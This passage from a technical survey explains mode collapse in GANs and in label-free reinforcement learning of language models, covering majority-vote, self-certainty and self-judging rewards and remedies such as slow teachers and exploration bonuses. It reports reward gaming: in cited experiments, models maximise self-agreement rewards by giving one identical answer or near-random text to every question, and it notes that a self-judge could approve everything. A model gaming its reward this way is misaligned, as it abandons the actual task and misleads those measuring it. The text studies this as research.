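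With ten unrolled steps, Metz and colleagues' GAN covered all eight clusters in the ring. They also tested unrolling on a dataset with 1,000 modes, in which each image combines three handwritten digits. Ten unrolled steps raised the average number of modes covered from 31 to 327 when the discriminator was a quarter of the generator's size, and from 628 to 817 when it was half the generator's size. A single unrolled step didn't reliably help, and doubling the discriminator's size increased coverage more than unrolling did.

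Unrolling also reduces circling. If the first player in the product game simulates one step of the second, it minimizes x(y + hx) instead of xy. The extra hx² pulls x towards zero, and with h = 0.1 the distance from the origin falls to about 60% of its starting value in 100 steps.

*Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2016) introduced *minibatch discrimination*, which deals with variety more directly. An ordinary discriminator scores each image separately. If it scores one kind of image as especially realistic, the gradient pushes every generated image toward that kind. Once the images are identical, they all get the same gradient, so training can't separate them again. Salimans and colleagues gave the discriminator an extra input that measures how close each image is to the others in its batch. The discriminator can then classify a batch of near-identical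 images as fake even if each image would pass as real on its own.

VICReg's variance term serves a similar purpose to minibatch discrimination, but its designers had to choose the required spread, whereas the discriminator learns it from real batches. Human annotators could distinguish handwritten digits generated with minibatch discrimination from real ones only 52.4% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This is strong evidence of quality, but people looking at individual samples can easily fail to notice that a mode is missing. Minibatch discrimination also doesn't help with the Dirac-GAN, where all the samples should be identical.

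The *Wasserstein loss* changes how the discriminator measures the gap between real and generated data. It approximates the earth-mover distance, which is the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other, where work is the amount moved times the distance it moves. In the Dirac-GAN, the earth-mover distance is |θ|. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is log 2 for every θ except 0, so it doesn't show whether the generator is getting closer. *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) reported that its method drastically reduced mode dropping and no longer needed a careful balance between the two networks.

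But a better distance doesn't stop the circling unless the discriminator adjusts quickly enough as the generator changes. The Wasserstein method limits the discriminator's slope, and in the Dirac-GAN the best slope jumps from −1 to 1 as the generator crosses 0. Mescheder and colleagues proved that training with a fixed number of discriminator updates per generator update generally doesn't reach the equilibrium in this example. The popular variant WGAN-GP doesn't converge on it either. It penalizes slopes whose size differs from 1, so the discriminator keeps moving the generator even after the generator has matched the data. Both methods have still produced good images, so failing on the Dirac-GAN doesn't make a method useless.

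*Two learning rates* are another way to help the discriminator keep up. If it learns faster than the generator, it stays closer to its best response, as the original convergence proof requires. But the product game still diverges. With step sizes h₁ and h₂, the circle becomes an ellipse, and the average growth per step is √(1 + h₁h₂), which is greater than 1. Mescheder and colleagues found that separate rates didn't help the Dirac-GAN either, where the discriminator has no best response because a steeper slope is always better unless θ is exactly 0. They thought separate rates might still help with the Wasserstein loss, which limits the slope.

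GANs can also lose variety when one network learns much faster than the other. In the teaching notebook *GAN Training Pitfalls*, Fuge (2025) trained GANs on a ring of clusters. The samples ended with a diversity score of 0.06 when the discriminator's learning rate was 100 times the generator's, and 0.34 when the generator's was ten times the discriminator's. A third run scored 4.61 with spectral normalization, which limits how sharply the discriminator's output can change. That run also used different learning rates and lasted twice as long, so the notebook doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the normalization.

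### A modern baseline

By the 2020s, leading GANs relied on a long list of tricks whose separate effects few people understood. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, removed most of them. Their model, R3GAN, keeps the two-player game and the gradient penalties, and applies both R₁ and R₂. It replaces the usual objective with a *relativistic* one, which an earlier researcher had proposed:

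$$\mathbb{E}_{z,x}\big[f\big(D(G(z))-D(x)\big)\big]$$

Here D is an unrestricted score and f(t) = −log(1 + e^(−t)). As in the Dirac-GAN, a higher score means the sample looks more fake. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of a generated sample and a real one.

The pairing matters because a conventional discriminator only has to separate real samples from generated ones. If a single boundary separates them, the generator can improve its score by moving all its samples to the same place just across it. Sun, Fang and Schwing (2020) proved in *Towards a Better Global Loss Landscape of GANs* that a class of conventional losses has exponentially many *bad basins*, regions that look like mode collapse and where training can get stuck. The relativistic loss has no bad basins, but Huang and colleagues proved that plain gradient descent on it doesn't always converge, so it still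 needs the penalties.

They tested the ingredients separately with a small network on the dataset of 1,000 digit combinations. With only R₁, training diverged early under both the conventional and the relativistic loss. With R₁ and R₂, training was stable under both, but the conventional loss covered only 693 of the 1,000 modes, while the relativistic loss covered them all. This is good evidence that stability and variety are separate problems, since the conventional GAN still missed modes after its training became stable.

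The full R3GAN also covered all 1,000 modes, compared with 940 for StyleGAN2, a leading earlier model. It did so without *minibatch standard deviation*, a trick that also gives the discriminator information about how much the samples in a batch vary. In an earlier GAN, that trick raised coverage only from 857 modes to 881.

Huang and colleagues measure image quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of real and generated images as a pretrained classifier represents them. A lower score is better. On photographs of faces at 256 × 256 pixels, StyleGAN2 scored 7.52 in a short training run. Removing its special features raised the score to 12.46. The new loss then lowered it to 11.65, and modern network designs lowered it to 7.05. Most of the improvement therefore came from the architecture, but Huang and colleagues argue that a stable loss made the new architecture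 possible. After full training, R3GAN reached 2.75, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2.

### Does scale alone cure mode loss?

There is little direct evidence on the effect of size, because the available comparisons also change the loss or the architecture. The closest thing to a test is an experiment by Metz and colleagues, in which doubling the discriminator's size relative to the generator raised coverage from 31 modes to 628 without unrolling. Those networks were tiny by current standards, so the result may show only that a very weak discriminator can't detect missing modes.

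Larger GANs aren't necessarily more varied. The version of StyleGAN-XL for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, has 143 million weights across its two networks, while R3GAN has about 40 million. StyleGAN-XL has the better FID, 1.85 against 1.96, although it also uses a classifier pretrained on ImageNet, which can make its FID misleadingly good. But its *recall*, an estimate of how much of the real data's variety the generator covers, is lower, at 0.47 against R3GAN's 0.57.

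On ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, R3GAN's recall was 0.59, compared with 0.48 for BigGAN-deep, an earlier GAN. Many diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step and have no discriminator, reach about 0.63. Huang and colleagues didn't test R3GAN on higher-resolution ImageNet or on large text-to-image tasks. The results therefore support changing the loss, at least at moderate scale, but they don't show how a much larger conventional GAN would perform.

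### A bad optimum and bad dynamics

Collapse in representation learning is very different from collapse in GANs. A constant encoder minimizes its agreement loss. In the cat-and-dog game, an all-cat generator scores −0.95 once the discriminator has responded, although a better score of −1.39 was available. It also isn't at an equilibrium, since it would gain by switching to dogs.

A GAN has a good equilibrium because the discriminator keeps receiving real samples, which neither network can alter. Its designers can therefore keep the goal of matching the data and work on getting training to reach it. People who train encoders on agreement have to change the goal, or use something like a stop-gradient to keep training away from its minimum. The lesson from GANs is therefore mainly about training dynamics, while the one from encoders is mainly about objectives.

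Sun and colleagues found that the form of a GAN's loss also affects whether training gets stuck, which complicates this division. But a GAN stuck in a bad basin is still short of the best solution, so a training method that escaped the basin would help. By contrast, an encoder trained only on agreement just reaches the constant output sooner with a more effective optimizer.

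## Why does rewarding a language model for agreeing with itself lead to collapse?

Reinforcement learning on mathematics or code usually needs an answer key, which is expensive to produce, and for the hardest problems nobody may know the answers. Several groups have therefore replaced the answer key with a signal computed from the model's own outputs. A model trained this way resembles an encoder trained only on agreement, except that it starts with a great deal of knowledge. Its training signal includes nothing like the real images that a GAN's discriminator keeps receiving.

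### Rewards without an answer key

The simplest replacement is a *majority-vote reward*. The model answers a question many times, the most common final answer becomes the label, and each response gets a reward of 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. In a smoother version, each response's reward is the fraction of the other responses that agree with it. Both are *self-consistency rewards*, which reward answers for matching the model's other samples, whether or not they are correct. Some systems use the same vote to train a solver on problems generated by another model.

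*Self-certainty*, the reward used by Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, doesn't compare answers at all. A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Self-certainty measures how far these probabilities are from uniform, averaged over the response:

$$\frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o|}\mathrm{KL}\big(U\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x,o_{<t})\big)$$

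Here x is the question, o is the response, |o| is its length in tokens and U is the uniform distribution over tokens. The score is zero when the model gives every token the same probability, and it grows without limit as the model becomes more certain.

In *self-judging*, the model grades its own response. Yuan and colleagues used a written rubric for this in their self-rewarding training. In a narrower version, the model only judges whether a solution is correct.

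A model can get a top score on any of these rewards without reading the question. If it answers "7" to everything, it always agrees with itself. If it writes the same sentence every time with near-total confidence, its self-certainty is very high. If it approves every solution it judges, every solution earns full marks.

### What training does to one question

Suppose the model gives answer i to a question with probability p_i, and the reward for each response is the probability that another sample would agree with it. The reward for answer i is then p_i, and the average reward is S = Σp_j², the probability that two samples agree. The probabilities come from adjustable scores z_i, called logits, with p_i proportional to exp(z_i).

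Policy-gradient training makes each sampled answer more likely in proportion to its reward. Raising z_i raises the log-probability of answer i at a rate of 1 − p_i and lowers that of every other answer at a rate of p_i. Weighting these rates by how often each answer occurs and what it earns gives the average push on z_i:

$$p_i\cdot p_i-p_i\sum_j p_j\cdot p_j=p_i\,(p_i-S)$$

*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) builds its analysis on this equation. The push on z_i is half the slope of S with respect to z_i, so training raises S, the probability that two samples agree.

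If answer 1 is the most likely, the push on it exceeds the push on any other answer j by

$$(p_1-p_j)(p_1+p_j-S)$$

Both factors are positive, the second because S is an average of the probabilities and can't exceed the largest one. The leading answer therefore gains on all the others at every step, until it has nearly all the probability.

Now take a question where the most common answer is wrong, so that S = 0.16 + 0.1225 + 0.0625 = 0.345.

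| Answer | Probability | Push on its logit | Rate of change of its probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, most common | 0.40 | +0.022 | +0.007 |
| Right | 0.35 | +0.002 | −0.001 |
| Other | 0.25 | −0.024 | −0.007 |

The right answer's logit rises slightly, but its probability falls from the start because the wrong answer's logit rises faster. Training ends with the wrong answer near 100%. If the answer that starts at 0.40 is the right one, accuracy rises from 40% to nearly 100% under the same equation. Researchers call this *sharpening* because it exaggerates whatever preference the model already had.

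When training makes a model more likely to repeat an error, the change can also be hard to undo. Hwang and Hwang point out that once the right answer has disappeared from the model's samples, even a verifier that picks the best sample can't recover it.

The majority-vote reward behaves similarly. With two possible answers and three samples per question, its average push is p(1 − p)(2p − 1), the same as the agreement reward's. But voting among a limited number of samples adds randomness. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes errors where the model's most likely answer is wrong from errors where the sampled majority differs from the most likely answer. In the example above, the right answer would win a vote among 64 samples roughly three times in ten. A few such wins early in training could make it the model's most likely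 answer.

A penalty for moving away from a reference model limits sharpening only if the reference stays fixed and the penalty is large enough. With the penalized objective from the first section and β = 0.5, the best policy multiplies the odds of the winning answer by e², about 7.4. This raises the probability of an answer from 40% to 83%. If the new model becomes the reference, another round raises it to 97%.

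### Large gains without labels

In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used majority voting to train models on a benchmark's questions without using the answers, a method they call test-time reinforcement learning. For each question, the model wrote 64 responses for the vote and learned from 32 of them. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems. Its average over three mathematics benchmarks and one science benchmark rose from 31.1% to 54.9%, although its science score fell slightly. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, it did almost as well as a model trained on the true answers to the same questions.

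At the start of training on AIME, the majority vote picked the right answer for only 37% of the questions, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to the variety of wrong answers, and think it makes the rewards reliable enough to learn from. The most common answer made up only 16.6% of responses, so even when the vote produced a wrong label, most wrong responses differed from it and correctly earned zero. But the 92% figure overstates how useful the rewards are, because when the label is wrong, every rewarded response is wrong. The correct zeros discourage scattered errors without teaching the model the right answer.

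The one-question equation can't explain all of the improvement. If the model settled on its most common initial answer to every question, its final accuracy would equal the initial accuracy of majority voting. On AMC, another mathematics competition, a smaller model finished more than 20 points above that level, so training on one question must have helped with others.

Some of this help may have little to do with mathematics. On the easiest problems in MATH-500, the smaller model's responses shrank from about 2,300 tokens to about 600, with a limit of 3,072. A model that learns to finish its answers and state them in the expected format will score higher without learning any new mathematics. In an extreme example from Zhao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-1.5B, which tended to repeat itself, went from 0.2% to 71.1% on a set of school arithmetic problems after training on self-certainty.

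### The fall after the rise

Longer training on more questions can destroy these gains. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by rewarding it for giving the most common answer among its 32 responses to each question. On competition problems outside the training data, its peak accuracy was about twice the original model's. With two of the three training sets, it matched a model trained on the true answers. With the third, DAPO, a harder set of about 17,000 problems, accuracy peaked after 400–600 steps and then collapsed. Training on the true answers kept improving accuracy past that point.

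As accuracy collapsed, the majority-vote reward jumped. The model was writing almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every question. Shafayat and colleagues point out that a model can trivially maximize this reward by giving an identical response to every input. Their penalty for drifting from the original model had a weight of only 0.001, which was too small to prevent this.

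He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, tested whether better settings would prevent the collapse. They tuned five rewards separately on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and all five raised accuracy at first and lowered it later. The most stable configuration they found collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the DAPO dataset.

The rewards failed in different ways. Rewarding the product of all the token probabilities led to very short answers, because every extra token lowers the product. Two rewards based on average confidence led to repetitive text, because repeated phrases are easy to predict and raise the average. Majority voting and self-certainty deteriorated more slowly.

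Self-certainty had looked promising in shorter runs. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 problems with self-certainty as the reward, and its MATH-500 score rose from 54.4% to 61.2%, compared with 63.6% for training on either true answers or votes. Its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark unrelated to the training data, rose from 9.3% to 15.3%, while the other two methods scored about 8.5%. But *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) found that self-certainty can keep rising while accuracy falls. Self-certainty is an average over tokens, so it can be high even if the model is very unsure about a few of them, and those few may be the ones that matter.

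Self-judging has worked better than rewarding agreement in the one direct comparison. He and colleagues trained two small models on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. The model wrote a solution, then answered a second prompt asking whether the solution was correct, and its verdict set the reward. The verdicts became less accurate around step 200 but then recovered, and true performance kept rising. An instruction-tuned model improved from just over 60% to over 80%.

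He et al. count this as an external reward, because checking a sum is much easier than finding one. But the judge is the model being trained, so the reward isn't external, and the model could still earn full marks by approving every answer. The models didn't do this in these runs, though the base model learned with only one of the two judging prompts the researchers tried. Most work that people want a model to judge is also harder to check than a sum. Yuan et al. did test self-judging on open-ended tasks, but they ran only three rounds of training, which is too few to show whether it would eventually collapse.

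### When the starting point favours the truth

To isolate sharpening, He and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model on each of 25 problems, rewarding it for confidence. In 22 cases, the model became more confident in the answer it already preferred, whether that answer was right or wrong. In the other three, its preferred answer changed, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong.

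They also proved that under majority voting, the model's answer to each question converges to the initial majority answer. The proof assumes that the winning answer never changes and that every update raises its share of the vote, so it doesn't cover those three exceptions.

If sharpening is the main effect, the outcome should depend on how often the model's preferred answers are right to begin with, and the evidence supports this. On DAPO, nearly all of the rewards from Qwen2.5-1.5B's votes were wrong by step 200. More than 80% of the rewards stayed correct throughout for a related model of the same size that had already learned from a stronger model's reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40, though it is much larger. Zuo and colleagues found a similar pattern across difficulty levels in MATH-500, where their smaller model gained 45 points on the easiest problems and 17 on the hardest.

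He and colleagues turned this into a test of a model's prior knowledge. They counted the training steps until fewer than 1% of the vote-based rewards were correct, which happens when all the responses agree and nearly all are wrong. Among the seven models tested, those that took longer to collapse also gained more from ordinary training on true answers. Seven models is a small sample, but the result suggests that the time to collapse depends on what the model already knows.

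Training a model on wrong majority answers can still improve its accuracy on other problems. In another experiment, He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which nearly every initial majority answer was wrong. After 100 steps, the majority answer was wrong on every training problem, but accuracy on AIME and AMC had improved. Training had reinforced the errors on the 32 problems while also strengthening preferences that happened to be right elsewhere.

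### Why more questions make it worse

When a language model is rewarded for agreeing with itself, more training data makes collapse more likely, although more data usually protects a model from learning something silly. He et al. trained on subsets of DAPO for 600 steps each. The model stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. They repeated the smaller sizes with three random seeds, and the model never collapsed with 32 problems and always collapsed with 512.

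The one-question equation doesn't explain this, or why different questions should end up with the same answer. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, attributes both to the weights that questions share. His model has N yes-or-no questions, and the log-odds of answering "yes" to question i are

$$z_i=u_i+\lambda v$$

The parameter u_i affects only question i, v affects every question, and λ is the strength of the shared effect. In a language model, v could be a preference for a particular number or for short answers. With three samples per vote, the log-odds change on average in proportion to

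$$\frac{1}{N}F(z_i)+\lambda^2\,\overline{F},\qquad F=p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

where p is the probability of "yes" and F̄ is the average of F over all the questions. The first term sharpens each question separately, and it gets weaker as N grows because each question gets a smaller share of the training. The shared term doesn't get weaker, since every question contributes to it.

Suppose half the questions lean towards "yes" and half lean equally towards "no", so the shared pushes cancel. If v then tilts slightly towards "yes" by chance, the model becomes more confident on the first half and less confident on the second. When the preferred answers have a probability below about 79%, more confidence means a stronger push, so the "yes" pushes outweigh the "no" pushes and the tilt grows. Above 79%, more confidence means a weaker push, so the tilt shrinks.

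If the model becomes confident in its answers quickly, it therefore keeps separate answers to the questions. With many questions, its confidence in each answer grows slowly, so the tilt has time to flip the minority and cause collapse. With λ = 0.1 and preferred answers starting at 62%, the tilt can grow by a factor of about 1.7 with 100 questions, 13 with 500 and 170 with 1,000. In Ding's simulations with these settings, collapse became more likely than not at about 536 questions. Well above that number, accuracy fell from 80% to 50% while the reward rose to nearly 1. Halving λ multiplies the threshold by about four, or slightly more.

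This fits the experiment on subsets of DAPO. Each step used 32 problems, so over 600 steps a model given a set of 32 problems trained on each one 600 times, compared with about 37 times for a model given 512.

Ding also tested the mechanism in a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models. He trained it to determine whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. One version, built so that no change to its weights could push all the answers the same way, never collapsed. When he added a shared bias back, collapse returned, and with a strong enough bias it happened in virtually every run. This is good evidence that a shared direction can cause collapse, because he changed little else.

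The formula is less reliable at predicting when a real network will collapse. For one network it predicted a practically zero risk, yet 17 of 42 runs collapsed. In some networks, the strength of the sharing changed during training, which the theory doesn't allow for. Ding didn't test any pretrained language models, so the explanation for the threshold between 128 and 512 problems is plausible but unconfirmed.

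Shared weights can also help prevent collapse. If becoming more confident about one question makes the model more confident in its existing answers to others, its confidence rises faster on all of them and the tilt has less time to grow. In Ding's theory, enough of this sharing prevents collapse for any number of questions. Sharing may also partly explain how Zuo and colleagues' models could beat their own initial majority vote.

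### How close is the match with encoder collapse?

The most important similarity is that a constant answer, like a constant embedding, gets the best possible score without using any information about the input. Shafayat and colleagues' model had enough mathematical knowledge to double its accuracy, yet it still ended up giving one answer to everything. This counts against the objection in the first section that a language model's knowledge might keep it away from such empty solutions. The collapse was an optimization artifact, because the model had no partner to coordinate with.

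But the two objectives rank good solutions differently. In representation learning, a useful encoder scores slightly worse than a constant one. Under the self-agreement objective, a model that confidently gives the right answer to every question gets exactly the same reward as one that always answers "7" or one that has settled on an arbitrary answer to each question. The starting point and the path of training therefore determine which of these models results.

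Pretraining often gives a language model a good starting point. When a capable model answers the same question several times, its correct answers tend to agree and its wrong answers tend to differ, so rewarding agreement makes it more accurate at first. An encoder with random starting weights has no such advantage. This explains why self-consistency training can work well for hundreds of steps, whereas SimSiam without its stop-gradient collapsed almost immediately.

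The advantage is weakest on hard questions. While the model in the worked example is unsure, its average reward is only 0.345, but it would get 1 by always giving the same answer. If it can't work out the correct answer, giving a fixed one is the easier way to raise its reward. Shafayat and colleagues suspect this is why collapse came sooner on DAPO than on an easier training set. Stronger models should find fewer questions hard and so may train for longer before collapsing, but the main experiments that ended in collapse used models with between 1.5 and 8 billion weights, far smaller than today's leading systems.

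## Do the remedies of representation learning work on language models?

Self-consistency training already includes a stop-gradient, the remedy that kept SimSiam from collapsing. The trainer counts the votes, gives each response a reward and treats that reward as a constant when computing gradients, so the runs that collapsed did so despite the stop-gradient. Researchers have since borrowed other remedies from vision, including second views, slowly updated teachers and terms that encourage variety. Some of these have kept training stable where plain majority voting collapsed.

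### A stop-gradient changes only the speed

For one question, the average agreement reward is S = Σp_j², and the push on the logit of answer i is p_i(p_i − S) when the reward is held fixed. Without a stop-gradient, the trainer would differentiate S itself. Raising z_i raises p_i at a rate of p_i(1 − p_i) and lowers every other p_j at a rate of p_i p_j, so

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial z_i}=2p_i\cdot p_i(1-p_i)-\sum_{j\neq i}2p_j\cdot p_ip_j=2p_i\,(p_i-S)$$

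This is exactly twice the gradient with the reward held fixed, because agreement involves two samples from the same distribution and each contributes half. The stop-gradient removes one half and leaves the other, which points in the same direction. Training therefore passes through the same probabilities and ends at the same answer, but takes twice as long.

An encoder without a predictor behaves the same way. In the two-weight model, the stop-gradient then only halves how fast the encoder's weight w shrinks to zero.

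SimSiam benefits more because its trained predictor makes the two branches different. The gradient on w then has two unequal parts:

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=\underbrace{wp\,(r-p)}_{\text{from the prediction}}\;-\;\underbrace{w\,(1-pr)}_{\text{from the target}}$$

Here p is the predictor's weight. The target's part shrinks the encoder whenever pr is below 1, while the prediction's part vanishes once the predictor reaches p = r. Removing the target's part therefore lets the encoder settle at a useful size. Self-consistency training has nothing like a predictor, because the sample and its reward come from the same distribution.

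Raising the sampling temperature, which makes responses more random, also doesn't change where training ends. Hwang and Hwang show that in the one-question model, the temperature affects how fast the probabilities collapse but not whether they do.

### A second wording of each question

An encoder can learn from two views of the same photograph, and *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) similarly trains a language model on two wordings of the same question. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, rephrased each training question without changing its mathematics. The model being trained wrote eight responses to each wording, and the most common answer to one wording became the label for the responses to the other.

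The one-question model shows when this should help. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the wrong one has probability p under the original wording and q under the paraphrase. If each response's reward is its chance of agreeing with a response to the other wording, and the two wordings share no weights, then

$$\frac{1}{p(1-p)}-\frac{1}{q(1-q)}$$

stays constant during training. So when the wordings favour different answers, the one that starts with more confidence wins. If the model is 60% sure of the wrong answer under the original wording and 70% sure of the right answer under the paraphrase, it ends up right under both. Plain voting on the original wording alone would have ended with the wrong answer. But if the more confident wording is the misleading one, the paraphrase spreads the mistake. The trivial optimum also remains, since a model that answers "7" to everything agrees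 with itself under any wording.

On MATH, a training set of 7,500 competition problems, the paraphrase method stayed stable while plain voting and two confidence-based rewards collapsed. On DAPO-14k, the English part of DAPO, which has about 14,100 problems, the paraphrase method collapsed too. Zhang and colleagues suggest that MATH problems may allow more varied rephrasing. But DAPO-14k is also larger and harder, and both size and difficulty have made collapse more likely in other experiments. Training on 7,500 problems from DAPO-14k would at least remove the difference in size.

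Even on MATH, some of the gain may come from having extra questions. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base by plain voting on both wordings as if they were unrelated, and it scored 80.2% on MATH-500. When they labelled each wording with the other's vote, it scored 81.2%, a difference of five problems. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the difference was 2.2 points.

### A slowly updated teacher

Zhang and colleagues' other method uses a moving-average teacher, as BYOL does, and labels the student's responses by the teacher's majority vote. It stayed stable on both MATH and DAPO-14k. The table gives the percentage accuracy of Qwen3-8B-Base after training on DAPO-14k. GSM8K is a set of school arithmetic problems.

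| Source of the training labels | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AMC | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | 86.6 | 87.2 | 61.8 | 24.6 |
| Student's own vote | 78.6 | 91.7 | 50.0 | 11.3 |
| Student's vote on the other wording | 78.4 | 88.0 | 51.2 | 11.9 |
| Frozen teacher's vote | 78.0 | 88.4 | 51.7 | 15.9 |
| Slowly updated teacher's vote | 80.6 | 94.0 | 54.4 | 16.4 |

The scores for training on the student's own vote probably come from before the collapse, since the accuracy of the vote's labels later fell to nearly zero. On GSM8K, training with the slowly updated teacher gave better results than training on the true answers, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to GSM8K being an easier benchmark. On the three harder benchmarks, training on the true answers scored six to eight points higher.

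Freezing the teacher keeps its votes from collapsing but also from improving, because training can't change them. Their accuracy stayed nearly flat, while the accuracy of the updated teacher's votes rose steadily.

A slow teacher does not change which answer wins in the one-question model. The teacher starts as a copy of the student, so both prefer the same answer. The student moves towards that answer and the teacher follows. Any improvement in the accuracy of the labels must come from another source, such as learning on one question that helps with another.

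The stability may also depend on the schedule. Early in training, the teacher's weights move about 1% of the way toward the student's at each step, but by the end they move only about 0.01%. The published curves for DAPO-14k cover about 300 steps. Plain voting collapsed within that time, so the teacher clearly helped. But the most stable configuration that He and colleagues tested without a slow teacher lasted about 1,000 steps before it collapsed, so training with the teacher might still collapse after step 300.

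In *M-GRPO*, Bai, Wu and colleagues (2025) first tried a simpler remedy, taking more samples per question. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on MATH by majority vote. The model's best score on MATH-500 was 75.2% with 16 samples, 79.2% with 64 and 76.2% with 128. More samples slowed the collapse but did not prevent it. The one-question model predicts this, because a larger vote identifies the language model's most common answer more reliably without changing which answer that is.

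Their own method adds a slowly updated teacher model to the vote. Of every 32 responses, 24 come from the current model and eight from the teacher. The method also discards responses whose token probabilities show unusually little uncertainty. At the end of training, the model scored 79.75% on MATH-500. With plain voting, it ended at 47.5%, below the 61.5% it scored before this training, although its best checkpoint had reached 79.2%.

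The main benefit was therefore that training no longer had to stop at the right moment. This is valuable without labels, because Bai and colleagues picked the plain run's best checkpoint by hand using its accuracy, which can't be measured without labels. The teacher's influence is limited, however, because its eight votes can't change the label once 17 of the current model's 24 responses agree, unless the filter removes some responses. Bai and colleagues trained only on MATH, so it is unknown whether such a weak teacher would also be enough on DAPO-14k.

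### How general are the gains?

*One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) reviews a related family of methods called on-policy self-distillation. The student model writes a response, and a copy of the model that is also given extra information, such as a worked solution, scores each token. The student is then trained to match the copy's probabilities.

Robert and Qader argue that three rules from vision apply here: gradients should never flow into the teacher, the teacher should change more slowly than the student, and the two should have different roles. The roles differ in BYOL because of the predictor, and in self-distillation because of the teacher's extra information. In *Co-rewarding*, the teacher gets the same question as the student, so the two differ only in how old their weights are.

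Vision researchers disagree about whether the slow teacher is necessary, because SimSiam works without one. Robert and Qader report that nobody has separated its effect on language models from that of the stop-gradient. Self-consistency training comes close to such a test, since it has a stop-gradient but no slow teacher, and it collapses. But it also lacks a predictor, so the missing teacher may not be the cause.

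How best to update the teacher is also unsettled. CGTR, a 2026 method that Robert and Qader describe, keeps the teacher frozen until the student's reward has improved. The argument for this is that a moving-average teacher absorbs some of the student's errors at every step. But this rule would be risky without labels, because the self-consistency reward jumps just as accuracy collapses.

Their review also gives reasons to distrust small gains. AIME has only 30 questions, so one question is worth more than three points, and two sets of samples from the same model can differ by as much as 15 points. Some models saw the 2024 questions in pretraining. Qwen models can improve even when the training signal is random, which researchers have not found in Llama and OLMo models.

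These cautions give reason to doubt Bai and colleagues' gain of about two points on AIME 2024 over plain voting's best checkpoint, but they don't explain a gap of 32 points on MATH-500 between two finished runs of the same model. The Qwen effect also can't explain all of Zhang and colleagues' results. When they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on DAPO-14k, it scored 49.8% on MATH-500 with the slow teacher, 42.8% with plain voting and 49.4% with true answers, though this is only one small model. There is good evidence that a slow teacher delays collapse in runs of a few hundred steps, but much weaker evidence that it leads to better answers than stopping a plain-voting run before it collapses.

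### How much exploration is enough?

Variance terms keep an encoder's embeddings apart, and exploration terms do something similar for a language model's answers. The simplest one pulls the probabilities towards a uniform distribution. With n possible answers and a pull of strength c, the push on each logit in Hwang and Hwang's model becomes

$$p_i\,(p_i-S)+c\left(\tfrac1n-p_i\right)$$

They proved that the outcome depends on two boundaries, 1/n and n/(4(n − 1)). For ten answers, these are 0.10 and about 0.28.

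When c is below 0.10, one answer nearly always takes over, the one that was most likely at the start. With c = 0.05, it ends with about 95% of the probability. When c is above 0.28, every starting point leads to the uniform distribution, so the model answers at random. Between 0.10 and 0.28, the result depends on where training starts, and preventing collapse takes a smaller c than reversing it. If the leading answer starts with 20% and the other nine share the rest equally, c must exceed 0.18 to stop it from taking over. If it starts with 40%, c must exceed 0.27.

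The boundaries also depend on the reward, so a strength chosen for one reward may be wrong for another. With majority voting among 16 samples, the boundaries are about 0.36 and 0.77 for ten answers.

Where the term enters the training algorithm also matters. Most of these experiments use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose each response also gets a rarity bonus equal to a constant times −log of the share of responses with the same answer. If seven responses in a group of eight agree, each of the seven gets 1 from the vote and the odd response gets 0, but the odd response's bonus is larger by the constant times log 7. GRPO therefore favours the odd response if the bonus is added before the division and the constant exceeds 1/log 7, or about 0.51.

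If the trainer adds the bonus after dividing by the standard deviation, the same constant is too small. The standard deviation of seven ones and a zero is 0.33, so the division triples the majority's advantage but leaves the bonus unchanged. The constant must then exceed about 1.55 to undo a collapse, or about 1.38 to prevent one from a varied starting point.

Hwang and Hwang tested this with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 128 problems from MATH-500, chosen so that half of the initial majority answers were wrong. They counted a problem as collapsed when one answer made up at least 95% of the samples, leaving out problems that were nearly settled at the start. After 200 steps without a bonus, 66–79% of the problems had collapsed. At most 2% had collapsed when a constant of 0.6 was added before the division, compared with 62–77% when it was added after the division.

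On deliberately difficult problems, the bonus for preventing collapse raised the share of problems for which at least one of 32 samples was right from 56.1% to 71.0%, but it lowered the accuracy of a single sample from 48.1% to 36.5%. When a separate model picked the best of 32 samples, accuracy was 60.3% for the untrained model, 52.6% after training without the bonus and 56.9% after training with it, so the bonus reduced the loss caused by training but did not eliminate it.

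An exploration term that treats all answers alike preserves their order of probability, so it can't make a right answer overtake a more probable wrong one. The proof of this covers only a single question whose probabilities don't depend on other questions. When questions share weights, the order can change, but the term still contains no information about which answer is right.

### Questions that only look different

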